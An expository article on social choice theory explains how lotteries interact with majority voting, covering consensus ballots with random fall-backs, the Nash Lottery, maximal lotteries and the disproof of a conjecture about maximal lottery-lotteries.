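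The options in this example lie on a line, with the musical in the middle, and preferences are single-peaked. This guarantees a Condorcet winner, but a lottery can still defeat it. For each probability $p$, Zeckhauser's test for larger groups counts the voters on the left who would give up the middle option for a chance $p$ of the left one, and adds the voters on the right who would give it up for a chance $1 - p$ of the right one. If the sum is a majority for some $p$, the middle option loses. In the club, 51 members with a strong dislike of compromise would be enough to defeat the musical, even if the other 50 were happy with it.

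Zeckhauser suggests that a political system that excludes lotteries may therefore let the centre dominate even when the left and the right would both prefer to gamble. Whether this is a fault depends on how bad people think the other side's victory would be. If football fans and ballet fans find each other's choice horrifying and the musical merely dull, no lottery between football and ballet will appeal to both groups more than the musical does.

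### Lotteries do not settle a majority cycle

A lottery cannot make the outcome of a majority cycle stable, though it may seem a natural choice because no option has a better claim than the others. Suppose each voter in the three-voter cycle from the previous section values their second choice at $m$, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Voter | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | $m$ | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | $m$ |
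| **3** | $m$ | 0 | 1 |

Any two voters can elect any alternative, so with a shared coin they can impose any lottery. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer y to z. If z has any chance of winning, they can both gain by shifting that chance to y, so they will accept only lotteries between x and y. Similarly, voters 2 and 3 will accept only lotteries between y and z, and voters 1 and 3 only lotteries between x and z.

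The lotteries form a triangle with the three certain outcomes at its corners. Each pair accepts only the points on one side. No point lies on all three sides, so every outcome is unstable, whatever the value of $m$.

For example, if the three agree to an equal lottery, each expects $(1+m)/3$. Voters 1 and 2 can then move z's third of the probability to y. Voter 1 gains $m/3$ and voter 2 gains $(1-m)/3$, while voter 3 loses.

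### A consensus ballot with a random fall-back

These results depend on a majority's power to impose any outcome. Heitzig and Simmons propose a voting method that gives no majority this power. Each voter submits two ballots, one naming a "consensus" option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the option named on a randomly drawn favourite ballot wins.

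In their example, ten people choose between A (the status quo), B and C. Six like A best and four like B best, but all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. The six have no reason to accept C under plurality rule, because they can elect A, or under a rule that keeps the status quo if people fail to agree. With the random fall-back, blocking C leads to a lottery that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

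Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0. The fall-back lottery is then worth 0.6 to each of the six and 0.4 to each of the four, so all ten prefer C if the six value it above 0.6 and the four value it above 0.4. The larger group's threshold is higher because the lottery is worth more to them. If one of the six valued C at only 0.5, that person would block it.

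A group can always secure its share of the winning probability by naming its favourite on both ballots. Voters acting alone also have no reason to misreport their favourite, because the favourite ballot matters only if the method draws it, and it then decides the result.

Heitzig and Simmons prove that consensus can be stable in the super strong sense, even if coalitions plan before voting and share a new random signal. Their theorem assumes that voters name their true favourites and that at least one option is a "potential consensus", meaning that nobody considers it worse than the fall-back lottery and at least one voter considers it better. The stable outcomes are then exactly the unanimous votes, or lotteries between unanimous votes, that meet two conditions:

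1. Nobody prefers the fall-back lottery to any of the options that might win.
2. No other lottery over the options would help some voters without harming others.

Only the whole group can switch to a different consensus, and by the second condition the group has no reason to. A smaller coalition can only bring about the fall-back lottery by breaking the unanimity, and none of its members prefers that lottery to the agreed option. Conversely, if an agreement sometimes led to the fall-back lottery, the whole group could replace that part of the agreement with a potential consensus. If the agreement sometimes elected an option that one voter liked less than the lottery, that voter would block it.

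The theorem does not need voters to maximise expected utility. It makes four weaker assumptions:

- Preferences between lotteries are transitive, though voters may be unable to compare some of them.
- Each voter has one favourite option, and moving probability to it from another option is always an improvement.
- A voter who prefers an option to the fall-back lottery, or the reverse, still does so when both are mixed with the same third lottery.
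- A voter who would replace part of a lottery with the fall-back lottery prefers the fall-back lottery to at least one option in that part.

If voters do maximise expected utility and each has a single favourite, all four hold automatically.

The assumption that voters name their true favourites matters more. Suppose nine voters form three equal groups with different favourites, and everyone values C at 0.5. The fall-back lottery is worth ⅓ to each of them, so C is a potential consensus. But suppose the first two groups value another option, D, at 0.9, and the third values it at 0. The six voters in the first two groups could block C and all name D as their favourite. D would then win with probability ⅔, which is worth 0.6 to each of them, compared with 0.5 from C.

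This plan would not last, because any one of the six could raise their expected value from 0.6 to about 0.61 by naming their true favourite. If all six did so, their expected value would fall to ⅓. Heitzig and Simmons therefore describe consensus as a strong equilibrium when voters can name only their true favourites, and as a coalition-proof equilibrium otherwise.

The method may have no stable outcome if no single option is a potential consensus. Suppose two equal groups have opposite favourites, so the fall-back lottery is worth 0.5 to everyone. One compromise is worth 0.9 to the first group and 0.4 to the second, and another is worth the reverse. A fair coin toss between the two compromises is worth 0.65 to everyone, more than the fall-back lottery. But if voters know the result of the toss before they vote, someone in the group that lost will block the chosen compromise, because it is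 worth only 0.4 to them.

### Partial consensus

One stubborn voter can prevent a full consensus, so Heitzig and Simmons also considered outcomes in which only part of the group cooperates. In their simulations, voters and options had random positions, and voters preferred nearby options. The largest group that preferred one option to the fall-back lottery gave its share of the winning probability to that option, while each other voter's share went to that voter's favourite.

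More options made agreement easier. In one set of simulations with three options and ten voters, the cooperating group averaged 69% of the voters, and the result achieved 21% of the largest possible gain in total utility over the fall-back lottery. With 24 options and 1,000 voters, these figures rose to 92% and 76%. The simulations assumed that the group would cooperate, so they measure how good partial consensus would be but not how often voters would reach it.

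A follow-up by Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, studies two methods that find compromises from voters' ratings. The first is the Nash Lottery. If voter $i$ gives option $x$ the rating $r_{ix}$, it chooses the winning probabilities $p_x$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log\Bigl(\sum_x r_{ix}\, p_x\Bigr).$$

In the ten-voter example without C, this means maximising $6\log p + 4\log(1-p)$, so A wins with probability 0.6. Now add C, which the six rate $u$ and the four rate $v$. Starting from a certain win for C, moving a little probability to A changes the sum at the rate $6/u - 10$, and moving it to B changes the sum at the rate $4/v - 10$. C therefore wins for certain exactly when neither rate is positive, that is, when $u$ is at least 0.6 and $v$ is at least 0.4, the same thresholds as with the two ballots.

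The second method, MaxParC, uses conditional promises. A rating of 20 for an option means "I will approve this option if fewer than 20% of voters withhold approval." Once approvals are settled, the method draws a ballot at random and elects the most widely approved option among those that ballot approves. Suppose nine of the ten voters rate C at 20 and one supporter of B rates C at 0. Only 10% of the voters withhold approval, so the other nine approve C. C then wins with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. With the original two ballots, the same refusal would have reduced C's chance to zero.

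In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, voters were on average slightly less satisfied under methods that are fairer to minorities. On a scale from 0 for a voter's last choice to 100 for their favourite, plurality, approval voting and two other majority methods averaged about 67. MaxParC, the Nash Lottery and a simple Condorcet method averaged about 61, and drawing a ballot at random averaged 57. Most simulated voters usually preferred the results of the majority methods. MaxParC still left much to chance, as its most likely winner had an average winning probability of about 65%.

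### Maximal lotteries

Another kind of lottery, called a maximal lottery, always exists and uses only voters' rankings. Suppose two opponents each name an option, and the winner is the one whose option a randomly chosen voter prefers. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery. Because the game is symmetric, this strategy wins at least half the time on average against any option or lottery, counting ties as half a win. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion (2026)* therefore describes a maximal lottery as a randomised version of a Condorcet winner.

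If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only maximal lottery. Brandt, in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, gives an example without one:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 5 | c | a | b |

Here a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 4. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery picks a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Against a, for example, the lottery picks b a third of the time and loses by 6 votes, and picks c half the time and wins by 4, so on average it ties.

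Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that choosing maximal lotteries is the only method that meets two requirements along with some basic conditions. The first requirement is that if two electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. The second is that adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others. No method without lotteries meets both requirements. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the proof to a finite number of individual voters, whereas the earlier model records only the fraction of voters with each ranking.

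### Why a maximal lottery can be unstable

Maximal lotteries always exist, while strong equilibria often do not, because the two concepts compare lotteries differently. Zeckhauser's voters vote for the lottery with the higher expected value. With maximal lotteries, voters compare the outcomes after the draw. In the 101 Club, 100 members prefer the lottery between football and ballet to the musical, but after the draw, the musical beats either one by 51 to 50. The maximal lottery therefore gives the musical probability 1. Brandl and colleagues note that comparing options after the draw removes Zeckhauser's cycles.

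Whether a lottery is maximal also depends on the preferences of voters outside a coalition. In the three-voter cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of ⅓. Voters 1 and 2 would both prefer a lottery that gives x a probability of ⅓ and y a probability of ⅔. If we draw one option from each lottery, each of these two voters prefers the new lottery's result with probability 4/9 and the maximal lottery's result with probability 2/9. For voter 3, these probabilities are 1/9 and 5/9. The differences cancel out across the three voters, so the new lottery does not beat the maximal one. Strong equilibrium doesn't take voter 3's loss into account, so the two voters who gain are enough to upset the outcome.

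A group could also use maximal lotteries as its voting rule, with each voter submitting a ranking. If the voters in the cycle value their second choice at 0.4 and rank the options honestly, each expects a payoff of about 0.467. With three voters and strict rankings, the rule always picks either one option for certain or all three with equal probability. No option is worth more than 0.467 to more than one voter, so honest voting is a strong equilibrium against fixed joint deviations. Plurality voting has no such equilibrium in this case.

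Honest voting is not stable if a coalition can randomise. Voter 1 can submit the ranking y, x, z, while voter 2 submits x, y, z with probability ⅓ and votes honestly otherwise. This elects x a third of the time and y the rest of the time, giving voter 1 an expected utility of 0.6 and voter 2 about 0.667. Only voter 2 randomises, so the two voters do not need a shared source of randomness.

How often a group would need a lottery depends on how often majority cycles occur. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. They also report simulations with up to 30 options, in which maximal lotteries gave a positive probability to fewer than four on average. They think lotteries are more acceptable for frequent, minor decisions, such as where colleagues should have lunch, than for electing a president.

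### Lotteries over lotteries

Maximal lotteries use only rankings, so they elect the musical in the 101 Club no matter how strongly the members prefer a coin toss. A maximal lottery-lottery is meant to fix this by treating every lottery as an option. To compare two lottery-lotteries, we draw one lottery from each and ask a random voter which of the two lotteries has the higher expected value for them. A maximal lottery-lottery would win at least as often as it lost against every other lottery-lottery.

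*Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a 2022 post by Scott Garrabrant, conjectures that one always exists and proves this for any finite set of lotteries, using the same kind of zero-sum game as before. The proof does not extend to all lotteries, because there are infinitely many and a tiny change in a lottery can switch a voter's support from one side to the other. Infinite games with such jumps may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, every choice loses to a larger one.

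The conjecture is false. A commenter on the post gave a counterexample with three options and 25 voters. AI found most of the disproof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified it.

| Number of voters | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disproof uses a weighted combination of five rival lotteries, three of them shifted slightly towards another lottery to win over voters who would otherwise be indifferent. If the shifts are small enough, every lottery loses to this combination on average. The combination is not itself a maximal lottery-lottery, because any such combination loses to one with even smaller shifts.

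Before the disproof, lorxus's *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* proved existence under a different definition, which compares lotteries by the geometric mean of the voters' expected values. The Nash Lottery also maximises this geometric mean. As a comment on the post points out, the proof does not settle the original question, and an option that most voters like best may lose under the new definition.

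Garrabrant's theorem for finite sets still holds, so a group that considers only lotteries with whole-percentage probabilities, for example, always has a maximal lottery-lottery over those lotteries.
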